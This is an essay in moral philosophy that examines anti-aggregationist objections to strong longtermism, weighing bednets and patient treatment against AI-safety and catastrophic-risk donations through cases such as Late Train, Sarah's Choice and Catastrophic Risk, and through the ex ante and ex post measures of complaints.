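# Anti-aggregationist objections to strong longtermism and to priority for catastrophic risk

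## Strong longtermism and the dispute over adding up claims

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which its defenders take to begin about a hundred years from now. Perhaps thousands of times as many people may live then as are alive today. The defenders argue that if we can even slightly affect whether those people live, or how well, doing so will often matter more than anything we could do for people now.

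Work on the far future usually gives each future person only a tiny extra chance of a benefit, so the argument for strong longtermism depends on adding up those chances across trillions of people. Many moral philosophers think we may not always add up benefits this way, particularly when someone else has far more at stake than any of the people whose benefits are being added. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper of July 2022, and Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), object to strong longtermism on this ground.

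Figures from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) illustrate the kind of choice at issue. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000. If that price held at scale, a billion dollars' worth would save about 250,000 people from malaria. The same billion could instead fund research and policy work on the safety of advanced AI. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and they suppose that the money would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. On the lowest of these figures, the donation has a one-in-100,000 chance of saving humanity's future. If the donor chooses AI safety, the money almost certainly makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and the 250,000 people whom the bednets would have saved die.

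### The longtermist case

The main reason to choose the second option is the number of people who may be still to come. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, offer a deliberately cautious estimate. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. If ten billion people live in each century, and humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of future people (the average weighted by probability) is 0.001 × 10,000,000 × 10,000,000,000, or 100 trillion. The figure is the same if humanity lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, at the same population. Neither calculation includes people living beyond Earth or conscious digital minds. When Greaves and MacAskill include them, even at low probabilities, they think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

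A one-in-100,000 chance of saving 100 trillion lives is worth a billion lives in expectation, or 4,000 times what the bednets achieve.

The cautious figure does not support every longtermist project. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 0.02 future lives if 100 trillion are to come. Spending $100 on the search for the remaining large asteroids saves only 0.00003. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite an older estimate for an asteroid deflection system that works out at $400 per life, but it is based on a far higher risk of an extinction-level impact. On the cautious population figure, the case therefore depends heavily on AI, where Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. On their main estimate, all three longtermist projects easily beat bednets.

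The case also needs the moral premise that when something happens does not affect how much it matters. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between preventing the torture of one person a decade from now and preventing the torture of two people a century from now, with no other consequences. It seems clear that we should save the two. Economists discount future money because we expect to be richer later and an extra pound is worth less to a richer person, but this reason does not apply to pain.

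Greaves and MacAskill draw two conclusions from this. *Axiological strong longtermism*, a claim about value, holds that in the most important choices we face, the best option is among those with the best expected effects on the far future, and that its benefits fall mainly in the far future. They mean choices about how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career a person should take up. *Deontic strong longtermism*, a claim about duty, holds that we ought to take such an option in those choices.

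One can accept the claim about value and reject the claim about duty. If a child asks you to wade into a shallow pond for her football, her joy might outweigh your ruined clothes. Wading in would then be best, but few people would call it a duty. If the child is drowning, you must wade in. Greaves and colleagues attribute the difference to the stakes, and think our position toward the far future resembles the drowning case. The general principle, which we can call the *stakes-sensitivity principle*, is that one ought to choose a near-best option when far more value is at stake than usual and no serious constraint or personal sacrifice stands in the way.

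Greaves and MacAskill then argue that the most important choices we face meet these conditions. The expected benefits are enormous, and moving a charitable donation from one cause to another requires little sacrifice from the donor and violates nobody's rights. They conclude that we ought to choose a near-best option. If axiological strong longtermism is true, the near-best options are the ones that do most for the far future.

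The principle is modest in some respects. It leaves room for absolute prohibitions, on torture for example, and for a parent's permission always to save their own child. Its defenders can also point out how odd morality looks without it. Kant notoriously held that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and the usual complaint is that he ignored what was at stake. Still, this is the point at which the argument passes from what would be best to what we must do, and Heikkinen's objection is aimed here. (Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, examines the same step in the light of a different problem, that our choices affect which people come to exist at all. Curran sets that problem aside and assumes that future people have claims on us just as living people do.)

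### Why many philosophers refuse to add

Curran introduces the opposing view with a case called Late Train. A driverless train is heading towards a man who lies unconscious on the track. A bystander can stop the train by pulling a lever, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. The delay will have no worse effects, such as missed urgent medical care or harm to the economy. Should the bystander pull the lever?

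Surely a train should stop to avoid running a man over, even if this makes its passengers late, and this seems true however many passengers there are. But if lateness is bad at all, and if we may add up its badness across passengers, then with enough passengers the total must exceed the badness of one death. Someone who decides by totals would then have to let the train run the man over.

One way to resist is to deny that small harms ever add up to something worse than a death, however many people suffer them. This is a claim about value, and if it were right it would directly threaten axiological strong longtermism. Curran sets it aside because it seems implausible, but suspects that much of the argument against longtermism would carry over to it. The other way is to allow that the outcome might be better if the passengers are on time and the man dies, but to insist that the bystander must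 save him anyway. A philosopher who takes this second position can accept everything Greaves and MacAskill say about the value of the far future and still reject the duty they derive from it. This is the position that matters for the rest of the dispute.

One possible justification for it, apart from our reaction to the train, appeals to what John Rawls and Robert Nozick called the separateness of persons. Each passenger suffers one delay, and nobody suffers all million of them. If we combine the delays into a single complaint and weigh it against the man's complaint of death, we treat them as though one person suffered them all.

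This is a powerful thought, but it may rule out more than most people want. Nobody suffers ten people's paralysis either, so if we can't add up harms because no one person suffers the total, we can't add up serious harms any more than trivial ones. The other common justification, which Curran takes from Frances Kamm, is more selective. It is based on respect for the person with the most to lose. If we tell a man facing death that we weighed his life against people's schedules, we fail to take seriously what is at stake for him. Telling him that we weighed it against other people's paralysis does not seem insulting in the same way.

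In this debate, a person has a *complaint*, or claim, against an option when another option would leave that person better off. The complaint is stronger the more the person stands to lose. *Aggregation* means adding up different people's complaints and deciding by the totals. Suppose, for illustration, that a complaint against death has a strength of 1,000, one against quadriplegia 600, and one against a headache 1.

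On a *fully aggregative* view, we add up every claim. A hundred headaches total 100, which is less than one death, so we save the person from death. If there were 1,001 headaches, we would prevent the headaches instead. Ten cases of quadriplegia total 6,000, so we prevent those rather than the single death.

On a *fully non-aggregative* view we never add. We compare complaints one at a time and, in general, act on the strongest. The best-known example is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Curran discusses in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). For Scanlon an act is right if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, one by one. Death beats a headache at 1,000 to 1, whether there are a hundred headaches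 or a billion. But death also beats quadriplegia at 1,000 to 600, so we would have to save the one person and leave ten others paralysed. (It does not follow that numbers never count. When the harms are equal, as in a choice between saving one life and saving two, Scanlon treats the additional person as a tie-breaker.)

Many people find the verdict about quadriplegia hard to accept, and *partially aggregative* views are meant to avoid it. On these views, we add complaints only when they are *relevant*, meaning close enough in strength to the strongest competing complaint. Quadriplegia is bad enough to be relevant to death, so we add the ten cases, which total 6,000, and prevent them. Headaches are not relevant to death, so no number of them can outweigh it. It is hard to say how close is close enough, and Curran's own argument depends on a test for this. Following Curran, we call both partially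 aggregative and fully non-aggregative views *anti-aggregative*.

### Complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed

This does not yet settle how to think about the far future. The people who might die in an AI catastrophe face death rather than headaches, and a complaint against death is normally as strong as complaints get. If their complaints are weak, it is because we have so little chance of helping them, so we need a way to measure complaints under risk.

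The two main proposals are based on *ex ante* and *ex post* complaints. An *ex ante* complaint belongs to a particular person we can identify before we know the outcome, and we measure it by the change in that person's expected well-being. An *ex post* complaint belongs to whoever turns out to be harmed, though we may not know who that will be. We measure it by the full harm, with a larger discount the less our act changes the chance of that harm.

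*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022) adapts an example from Norman Daniels that shows how much these can differ. In Dose Distribution, we have five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease. All five doses will almost certainly cure him, and without them he will almost certainly die. Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and we cannot tell which. Giving each of them one dose would protect them all.

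Measured ex ante, Bernard's complaint is one against near-certain death, while each of the five has a complaint against a one-in-five risk of death. One by one, Bernard wins easily. (Someone who added the five risks would get one whole death and a tie. On a partially aggregative view, everything depends on whether a one-in-five risk of death is relevant to near-certain death.)

Suppose, however, that we measure complaints ex post. If we cure Bernard, one of the five will die, and that person's complaint against death is as strong as Bernard's, even though we can't name them. This result doesn't require adding complaints together, because there is one such complaint on each side.

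Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that one of the five will fall ill, and a 40% chance that none will. Vaccination lowers the chance of a death in the group from 60% to zero. The ex post complaint is still against death, but we discount it to 60% of its full strength, so Bernard's is stronger. Ex ante, each of the five now has a 12% risk, and Bernard's complaint is stronger by a much larger margin.

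Ex post views would be unworkable without the discount. Curran's example is a new flight path that creates a tiny risk of a plane crashing on a small island and killing an inhabitant. If the complaint of the islander who might die were not discounted, it would take priority over any number of passengers' complaints about inconvenience, and we could hardly permit air travel at all.

Suppose instead that the risks are independent, and each of the five faces a one-in-five risk. Anywhere from none to five of them might die, so there are five possible ex post complaints, each discounted by the probability that at least that many people would die. The chance of at least one death is about 67%, of at least two about 26%, and of at least three about 6%, with very small chances of four or five. These sum to one expected death, as in the original case. But because the chances are spread differently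 over the possible outcomes, the strongest single complaint has only about two-thirds of its former strength, and on a fully non-aggregative view we would now favour Bernard.

Another of Curran's cases, Side Effects, suggests that neither measure is clearly correct. Exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease, and nobody can tell who. A pill removes the risk but makes everyone who takes it nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ex ante, a million people have a complaint against our handing out the pill and nobody has a complaint against our withholding it. Ex post, one person's complaint about certain death stands against a million complaints about nausea, and anyone who refuses to add up the nausea must hand out the pill. Judging by what each person knows, taking the pill is in nobody's interest, yet if we withhold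 it someone will certainly die. Curran argues that both measures raise problems for longtermism, and does not try to settle which is right.

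## Heikkinen's challenge and the dispute over high stakes

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, describes Lisa, who has to allocate a million dollars from a will that requires the money to be spent on medical treatment in the United States. She could buy a lifesaving treatment for one person, or she could set up a foundation to treat minor ailments. With a sensible mix of investment and spending, the foundation would run for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people.

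Lisa should save the one person on any anti-aggregative view, but on a fully aggregative view she should set up the foundation, since a million headaches are together as bad as a thousand deaths on the illustrative scale above. Heikkinen thinks strong longtermists, who rely on the same kind of aggregation, must also choose the foundation.

A longtermist might answer that strong longtermism, in its current form, concerns choices where the money could go to any cause, and Lisa's money can't. Heikkinen was responding to a 2019 version with looser limits, and accepts that the case may fall outside the claim. But real long-term projects can have the same structure. In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a billion dollars of grants to reduce the chance of a great-power war and to study how best to design global institutions. They suppose a 1% chance that a world government forms within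 a century or so. The grants would raise the well-being of an average life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts as long as civilisation does. If there will be a quadrillion future people, each $10,000 does as much good as saving 100 lives, while the same amount spent on malaria nets would save about three. Yet even if everything goes well, the average person gains about as much as an extra month in a life of eighty years. Someone who denies that many headaches can outweigh a death is unlikely to accept that many such gains can outweigh a child's death from malaria.

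### Small chances of large benefits

The possible benefits of most long-term projects are bigger than relief from a headache, but the chance of success is small. In Sarah's Choice, Heikkinen's other case, Sarah wants to do as much good as she can with a million dollars, which she may give to any cause. She could give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to extremely poor families, and make a large difference to about a thousand households. Or she could fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's fundamental research on AI, which would give her a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of a vast number of future people.

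If we measure complaints ex ante, the families' complaints are much stronger. Each family is almost certain to gain a great deal from the cash, while any particular future person gains only a tiny chance of benefiting. Heikkinen defends this way of measuring with a case adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die of a disease unless we give all of them vaccine A or all of them vaccine B. Vaccine A is 99% effective, so 10,000 children will die, and we have no idea which. Vaccine B always prevents the disease, but it kills children who carry a certain gene. Of the million, 10,000 carry it, and we know who they are.

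Surely we should choose A. But 10,000 children die either way, so if we look only at the complaints of those who turn out to die, we have no reason to prefer either vaccine. The vaccines differ ex ante, since every child runs a 1% risk of death under A, while some children are certain to die under B.

This is a good argument for giving ex ante complaints some role, but a weaker one for relying on them alone, because ex ante reasoning can also favour letting someone die, as in Side Effects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines a starker case. A villain has shut 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. We have to choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurements. Let death count as 0, a healthy life as 10 and a disfigured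 life as 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, an anti-aggregationist will insist on sparing her.

If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which one. Each hostage then has a 25-in-26 chance of a healthy life if the villain fires at the ordinary box, for an expected score of 9.62. If he fires at the others, the expected score is 9.52. So everyone is better off ex ante if he kills whoever is in the ordinary box. But the harms are the same as when the boxes were transparent, and it is hard to believe that making them opaque could make this killing right.

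But Sarah's Choice supports the anti-aggregationist only on the ex ante measure. A donor who prefers the ex post measure needs a separate argument, which Curran supplies.

### How much better is the long-term option?

Even on the ex ante measure, Sarah's Choice has a more serious problem. If a guaranteed benefit to one person always took priority over a small chance of a similar benefit for each of many others, we would have to save one dying patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccinations would save millions or trillions of lives. Mogensen says that nobody should take this view seriously, and concludes that aggregation is not the main obstacle to a longtermist duty.

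In a footnote, Heikkinen agrees that the view is unacceptable and follows Frick's way of avoiding it. In Frick's example, which Rüger sets out, a miner called Jones will die underground unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two of them on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, whose complaint is much stronger than any of theirs. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about 20 lives, and Frick thinks that giving Jones priority would then go too far. He holds that at some number of lives, which might be higher or lower than 20, we ought to let Jones die. Frick therefore adopts a pluralist view, on which both the strongest individual complaint and the total loss of life help make an act right or wrong.

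If numbers count in this way, they could count in favour of AI research. Heikkinen therefore stipulates that Sarah's long-term option has a higher expected value, but not overwhelmingly higher.

Longtermists say that the difference is overwhelming. On the cautious figures above, Sarah's AI donation would do as much good as saving a million lives. Even if we very generously count each of the thousand households that would receive cash transfers as a life saved, the AI donation would do a thousand times as much good. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population, it would do ten trillion times as much. If, on Frick's view, numbers become decisive somewhere near twenty to one, both ratios are far above that threshold.

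I think this makes the case much weaker against the longtermists' favourite example. It still supports an objection to long-term projects that do only modestly more good, and preventing pandemics may be one. Preventing pandemics does slightly less good than bednets if 100 trillion people are yet to live, and about eight times as much if 1,000 trillion are. At that margin, a pluralist could still prefer an equally cost-effective way of helping people with strong claims now.

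Heikkinen could fairly reply that the AI figures are little more than guesses. Frick's miners also differ from Sarah's future people. If we rescue Jones instead of making the mine safe for 1,000 others, about 20 of them will die. If Sarah helps the households, it is overwhelmingly likely that nobody will die as a result. A pluralist might care about the loss of life we can foresee without caring equally about an average produced by a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but this distinction doesn't follow from Frick's pluralism alone. Rüger objects that such pluralism is ad hoc, because we can hardly test a theory if we may appeal to total well-being whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. Without a stated threshold, we can't say with confidence what a pluralist would have Sarah do.

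### How the stakes are divided

The weakness in Sarah's Choice does not affect Heikkinen's claim that the longtermist argument goes wrong in relying on the stakes-sensitivity principle. According to this principle, we ought to choose a near-best option when enough value is at stake. The examples that make it attractive involve large individual claims. We may lie to a murderer to save ten people, each of whom has far more to lose than the murderer does from hearing a lie. Some would kill one person to save thousands, each of whom has as much to lose as the one.

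Suppose instead that we can prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, but only by leaving one person to die. With enough nails, the total value at stake is as large as we like. Yet it seems clear that we must save the person. The principle depends on how much is at stake but not on how the stakes are divided among people, and anti-aggregationists think the division is crucial.

One might object that preventing the broken nails isn't better, so the principle doesn't imply that we should do it. Mogensen, who rejects the principle because of a similar case, replies that sparing a large number of people some pain is better than sparing one person a slightly worse pain. Sparing a much larger number a pain slightly milder than that is better still. If we continue in this way, we eventually reach something trivial, and if each step is an improvement, the last outcome is better than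 the first.

Mogensen argues that the same steps cannot show that we *ought* to prevent the broken nails, because "ought to choose rather than", unlike "better than", need not carry over from step to step. He borrows an example from Frick and Kamm in which a runaway train is heading for five people. We ought to divert it onto one person rather than let it kill the five. We ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop the train but leave the person with a life barely worth living. It does not follow that we ought to divert the train rather than push the person, since pushing is better for the one and worse for nobody.

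Defenders of the principle sometimes suspect that their critics have misdescribed it. They deny that following it requires caring about an abstract quantity of good. They argue that someone can care about every person separately, give each one's interests their due weight, and end up choosing the option with the highest total. On this account, "maximising value" only summarises a choice made for the sake of those people.

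This is a fair answer to the charge that longtermists treat people as containers for well-being. It does not resolve the broken-nails case, because the disagreement there is over what it means to give each person's interests due weight. An anti-aggregationist also cares about everyone who might break a nail, but thinks none of them has a claim that could justify a death.

The same defenders have a better argument, which we can apply to Late Train. Suppose the bystander accepts that it would be better for the passengers to arrive on time and the man to die, but pulls the lever because she has a duty to save him. If we ought to hope for what is better, it seems that she should hope the lever jams, but it is very odd to have a duty and hope to fail in it. The anti-aggregationist can reply that how an outcome comes about also matters, so we should not always prefer the one with the most well-being.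 I find this plausible, but it also affects longtermists. If "best" means only "containing the most well-being", then a donor who learns that the long-term option is best has not yet learned which option to prefer.

### The retreat to the claim about value

That matters because longtermists can fall back on axiological strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the most plausible anti-aggregative views are about what we ought to do, so they don't count against the axiological claim. A philanthropist who wants to do the most good may not care much whether they have a duty to do it.

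Heikkinen replies that the claim about value is also the less surprising one, since a utilitarian would accept it almost at once. More importantly, most anti-aggregationists say that we must help the person with the strongest claim, not just that we may ignore the larger total. If so, it could be wrong for a philanthropist to fund the long-term project, however much good it does. Curran likewise argues that scepticism about aggregation threatens the claim that long-term work is permissible, as well as the claim that it is required.

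How well the fallback works therefore depends on how strong an anti-aggregative view we accept. Mogensen notes that the stakes-sensitivity principle fails if we *may* save the one person, however many people are on the other side. On this weaker view, there is no longtermist duty, but a donor may still choose AI safety because it does more good, a choice the stronger view rules out.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that if tiny benefits never counted, people would lack some duties they clearly have. Their examples are someone in Britain during the Second World War deciding whether to fight, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. In each case the expected benefit to any other particular person is tiny. But in at least some of these cases the person is clearly required to act, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake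 overall.

Heikkinen answers that on a partially aggregative view, tiny benefits count unless someone has a much stronger competing claim. We may have a duty to vote, but not if we have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and that the examples may therefore differ in a relevant way from the choice between helping people now and helping the far future.

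I think this deals with voting. The soldier's case is harder because he has a strong competing claim of his own. He may face a serious risk of death, while his joining up makes almost no difference to anyone else's prospects. If he must fight anyway, something other than any one person's tiny benefit has to outweigh his claim.

Heikkinen makes two more general remarks that might help. First, these examples raise the separate puzzle of how an act can be wrong when many people together cause a great harm but no single contribution seems to matter. Fully aggregative views face this puzzle too, because they add up the effects of one agent's act on many people, whereas here we would need to add up the acts of many agents. Second, a non-consequentialist can say that citizens have a duty to vote, whatever their votes achieve. One could say the same about fighting in a just war, though Heikkinen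 does not endorse even the claim about voting.

### Extinction and the advice to longtermists

Heikkinen thinks that preventing human extinction combines the problems in Lisa's and Sarah's choices. If humanity survives, a vast number of people will come into existence. This is plausibly a benefit to them, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Like Lisa's foundation, humanity's survival would reliably provide moderate benefits to a great many people. And as in Sarah's case, any one donation has only a tiny chance of making the difference.

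The comparison with poverty is doubtful. If coming into existence benefits someone at all, the benefit is presumably a whole life, which sounds more like rescue from death than relief from a minor ailment. Calling the claim weak because nobody is deprived if the person never exists comes close to denying that existence is a benefit. Heikkinen points out that denying this wouldn't help longtermists, who would then have comparatively weak reasons to keep humanity going. Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and their complaints are against death. The tiny chance of success weakens all these claims more than the supposed modesty of the benefit does, so the unsettled question about Sarah's numbers also applies to extinction.

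Longtermists might try to accept some limits on aggregation and keep the rest of their view by holding that we have a duty to the far future only when the claims of future people are close enough in strength to the strongest claims of people alive now. Lisa could then set up her foundation if it treated serious illnesses. Heikkinen doubts that many real projects would pass this test, because the larger a benefit in the far future is, the less sure we usually are of bringing it about. Work to prevent extinction would probably fail, and it is too central to longtermism to give up. Heikkinen therefore advises longtermists to argue that anti-aggregative views are false instead of trying to accommodate them.

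## Curran's argument from weak complaints

Sarah's Choice counts against longtermism only if we measure complaints ex ante and the long-term option isn't overwhelmingly better. Curran tries to remove both conditions with a case called Catastrophic Risk.

Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die and who will almost certainly live if treated. Alternatively, he can fund research on AI security. The 100 million people in one country face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and his donation would halve that risk.

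A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths. The donation halves that chance, which saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment. But each inhabitant benefits very little, because their risk of dying in the catastrophe falls only from 0.0001% to 0.00005%.

The people in Arthur's country are alive today, but Curran thinks most long-term projects have the same structure as Arthur's case, because we can't predict our effects on the far future with much confidence.

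Curran sets aside the problem of who will exist and grants longtermists that future people have ordinary complaints. Floris (2026) defends this assumption in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, arguing that people in the distant future already have a moral status as "expected persons", and with it at least some rights. Curran's chapter also holds the size of the future population fixed, so it doesn't address the thought that extinction would be bad because it would prevent trillions of lives. Curran targets only arguments from beneficence, our moral reason to do good for others, so the argument doesn't affect any self-interested reasons we might have to protect humanity's future.

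On the ex ante measure, a fully non-aggregative view favours the patients, because each patient stands to lose almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million has an expected loss of one two-millionth of a life.

On a partially aggregative view, Arthur's choice depends on whether the complaints of the 100 million are relevant to those of the patients. If they are, we add them up, get the equivalent of 50 deaths, and fund the research. If they aren't, we ignore them however many there are, so Arthur would have to treat the patients even if the country had 100 trillion inhabitants. Curran therefore needs no limit like Heikkinen's on how much better the long-term option is, but must show that the complaints are irrelevant.

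### Is a tiny risk of death relevant to near-certain death?

Curran finds little explicit discussion of how to test for relevance, so he returns to the reasons for restricting aggregation. One is that nobody experiences the sum of 100 million small changes in people's prospects, just as nobody experiences the sum of a million delays. The other is that it seems disrespectful to let a patient die so that other people can each be very slightly safer. The first reason would also rule out adding up serious harms, so a partially aggregative view has to rely on the second, which requires some account of which comparisons are disrespectful.

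Curran turns to Alex Voorhoeve for this. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) defends a partially aggregative view called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Philosophers still tend to start from this view, as Mann (2026) does in a thesis defending partially aggregative views. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) explains in more detail why some claims count and others don't.

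We can compare two people's claims impartially, in which case the stronger claim always takes priority. We can also take the position of the person with the weaker claim. Voorhoeve asks whether this person would still put a stranger with the stronger claim first if he cared about himself as much as morality permits and about strangers only as much as it requires.

Suppose a man is about to become paraplegic, a stranger is about to die, and the man has only enough money to prevent one of these. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but he may save himself. We can therefore sympathise with him if he presses his claim, so paraplegia is relevant to death. If he is only about to have a headache, he may not let the stranger die to avoid it. Even from his own point of view the stranger comes first, so headaches do not count against a death, however many there are.

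These verdicts are popular, at least among people who study philosophy. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but no number of headaches could. About 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could.

Curran turns the account into what she calls the *Sacrifice Test*. A complaint against one harm is relevant to a complaint against a worse harm only if a person would be permitted to let someone else suffer the worse harm to avoid the lesser one. A complaint that passes the test might still be irrelevant for some other reason, but Curran's argument requires only that complaints that fail it are irrelevant.

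To apply the test to risks, Curran describes a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is around, and without help she will probably die. The road is fairly dangerous and Harry can't see far along it, so if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him.

Surely Harry should cross. If so, a tiny risk of death fails the Sacrifice Test against a large one, and the 100 million complaints are no more relevant to the patients' complaints than headaches are. This looks even clearer given the numbers in Catastrophic Risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, cites an estimate of about one fatal injury for every ten million car journeys in the United States. At that rate, Arthur's research would reduce each inhabitant's risk of death by about as much as skipping five car journeys, and few people would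 think they could let a child die to avoid a risk that small.

Some people have told Curran that they react differently to more abstract cases, such as one where you can stop someone choking only by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. Curran isn't sure about sharing this reaction, and either way would give more weight to how we think about risk in everyday life, particularly if we want a theory we can use.

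This seems right about Harry, but apart from any question of abstraction, his situation differs from Arthur's because Harry is the only person taking a risk. Suppose that saving the ten patients required 100 million people each to run a separate five-in-ten-million risk of death. Any one of them, asked alone, should probably agree. If they all agreed, about 50 of them would die to save ten. The Sacrifice Test considers one person at a time, so its result is the same however many people have to run the risk. For simplicity, Voorhoeve considers only cases where we know what will happen to each person. The extension to risk is Curran's, and considering one person at a time is hardest to defend there.

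Francis illustrates this with a lottery that will pick 800 of New York's eight million people to be killed. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who faces certain death. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of being killed. If such a risk is irrelevant when compared with certain death, we must save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this can't be right. Anyone who agrees has a strong reason to try the ex post measure.

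### Independent and dependent risks

The ex post measure looks like good news for longtermists, because it no longer matters that each particular person's chance of benefiting is tiny.

Suppose that each of the 100 million faces an *independent* one-in-a-million risk, and that the research halves it. About 100 people will die if Arthur treats the patients, and about 50 if he funds the research. The research will very probably save between 30 and 70 people, and it is practically certain to save more than ten. Consider the 75th person to die. The chance that at least 75 people die is over 99% without the research and under 0.1% with it. That person's complaint therefore has almost its full strength, even though we don't know who the person is.

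Curran simplifies by treating this as 50 complaints against death, which is more than the patients have. An ex post anti-aggregationist can therefore favour the research. Distributing malaria nets has roughly the same structure. Each net reduces one person's risk by a limited amount, but if we hand out enough nets, we can be confident of saving many people.

Catastrophes are different because they involve *dependent* risk. If an asteroid hits or an AI system goes badly wrong, a great many people die together, and otherwise nobody does. In the original case, either all 100 million people die or none do, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 or 100 people die.

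The first person to die and the last would therefore die in the same event, and the research makes this event less likely by five in ten million. So there are 100 million complaints against death, and we must discount each by 99.99995%. On the illustrative scale where death counts for 1,000 and a headache for 1, each complaint has a strength of 0.0005, or one two-thousandth of a headache. Each person's ex ante complaint is equally weak, because when everyone shares the same fate, the chance that someone will die is no greater than the chance that any particular person will.

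Curran explains in the working paper that someone who accepts full aggregation can avoid this by adding up the 100 million complaints and then discounting the total, which would leave the equivalent of about 50 complaints. On a fully non-aggregative view, we can't add up the complaints. We have to compare each heavily discounted complaint with a patient's nearly undiscounted one, so the patients take priority.

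On a partially aggregative view, we again have to ask whether the 100 million complaints are relevant to the patients' complaints. Curran's answer depends on what Arthur could say to the patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that treating them would have meant about 50 other deaths. If the risks are dependent, he can't say this, because he is almost certain that nobody will die as a result of his treating the ten. Curran thinks it would then be disrespectful to let the 100 million complaints decide the matter. The Sacrifice Test seems to support this, since it would be wrong to refuse to save someone's life in order to avoid adding five in ten million to one's own risk of death.

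The chapter applies the same reasoning to a larger risk. In Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. We can either remove the risk with a cheap pill or almost certainly cure one man who already has the disease. The pill saves 5,000 lives in expectation. If the risks are independent, we can expect it to save about that many people, and their complaints can justify giving it. If the risks are dependent, we discount each complaint by 99.995%, and on a contractualist view we should cure the man.

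Greaves and MacAskill's AI donation falls between these two cases. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe discounts each person's complaint by 99.999%, so each complaint is very weak even on the longtermists' own figures. But the Sacrifice Test becomes less decisive as the risk grows. A one-in-100,000 risk is roughly that of 100 car journeys, and the 0.005% risk in Chancy Treatment is roughly that of 500. It is less obvious that Harry would have to accept the second risk to save a stranger. If he wouldn't, the test no longer shows that the complaints are irrelevant, and a partially aggregative view might imply that we should give the pill.

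### Expected value and what we expect to happen

Curran's argument implies that Arthur should fund the research if the risks are independent and treat the patients if they aren't. This may seem strange, since the expected number of lives saved and each person's chance of being saved are the same in both cases. Curran thinks it is less strange than it seems, because expected value isn't morally important in itself. It is a useful guide when it tells us roughly what will happen, and so what we could say to the people we don't help. "50 lives saved" is a fair prediction if the risks are independent, but if they are dependent, 50 is only the average of two outcomes, neither of which is close to 50.

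A defender of expected value would deny that a good outcome has to be likely before it can weigh heavily. Expected value already discounts the outcome by its probability, so ignoring the result because success is unlikely counts the improbability twice. Arthur can't tell the patients that 50 people would have died if he had helped them, but he can tell them that helping them carried a one-in-two-million chance of 100 million deaths. It isn't clear why the patients should accept the first explanation but never the second. If they ought to accept the second, Curran's argument against partial aggregation fails.

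Another argument for this point does not appeal to expected value. Francis argues that a claim's strength and relevance can't depend on whether we would satisfy other people's claims at the same time, because otherwise we aren't considering people one by one. In the New York lottery, if we should save the 800, Francis thinks it must be because each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-10,000 risk is relevant to Ted's claim. That claim would still be relevant if only one New Yorker were in the lottery, or if the risks were tied together so that there was a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million would die and otherwise nobody would. Francis concludes that we should remove this risk rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the research.

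Curran could reply that the strong complaints in the lottery belong to the 800 people who would be picked, whoever they are, and that tying the risks together makes these complaints disappear. But Francis doubts that anyone could have such a complaint. If a single New Yorker entered the lottery alone, her claim would be weak, and it is hard to see how her neighbours' entering could make it strong.

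Francis's argument is the most serious challenge to Curran's treatment of dependent risks, because it uses the anti-aggregationist's own idea that we should consider people separately. An ex post theorist can reject Francis's principle, but then needs another explanation of why headaches don't add up to a death. The argument is less damaging to someone who is willing to save Ted. Francis and Curran also disagree about respect. Francis doesn't think we would disrespect the Texans by protecting the New Yorkers instead.

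### When to discount

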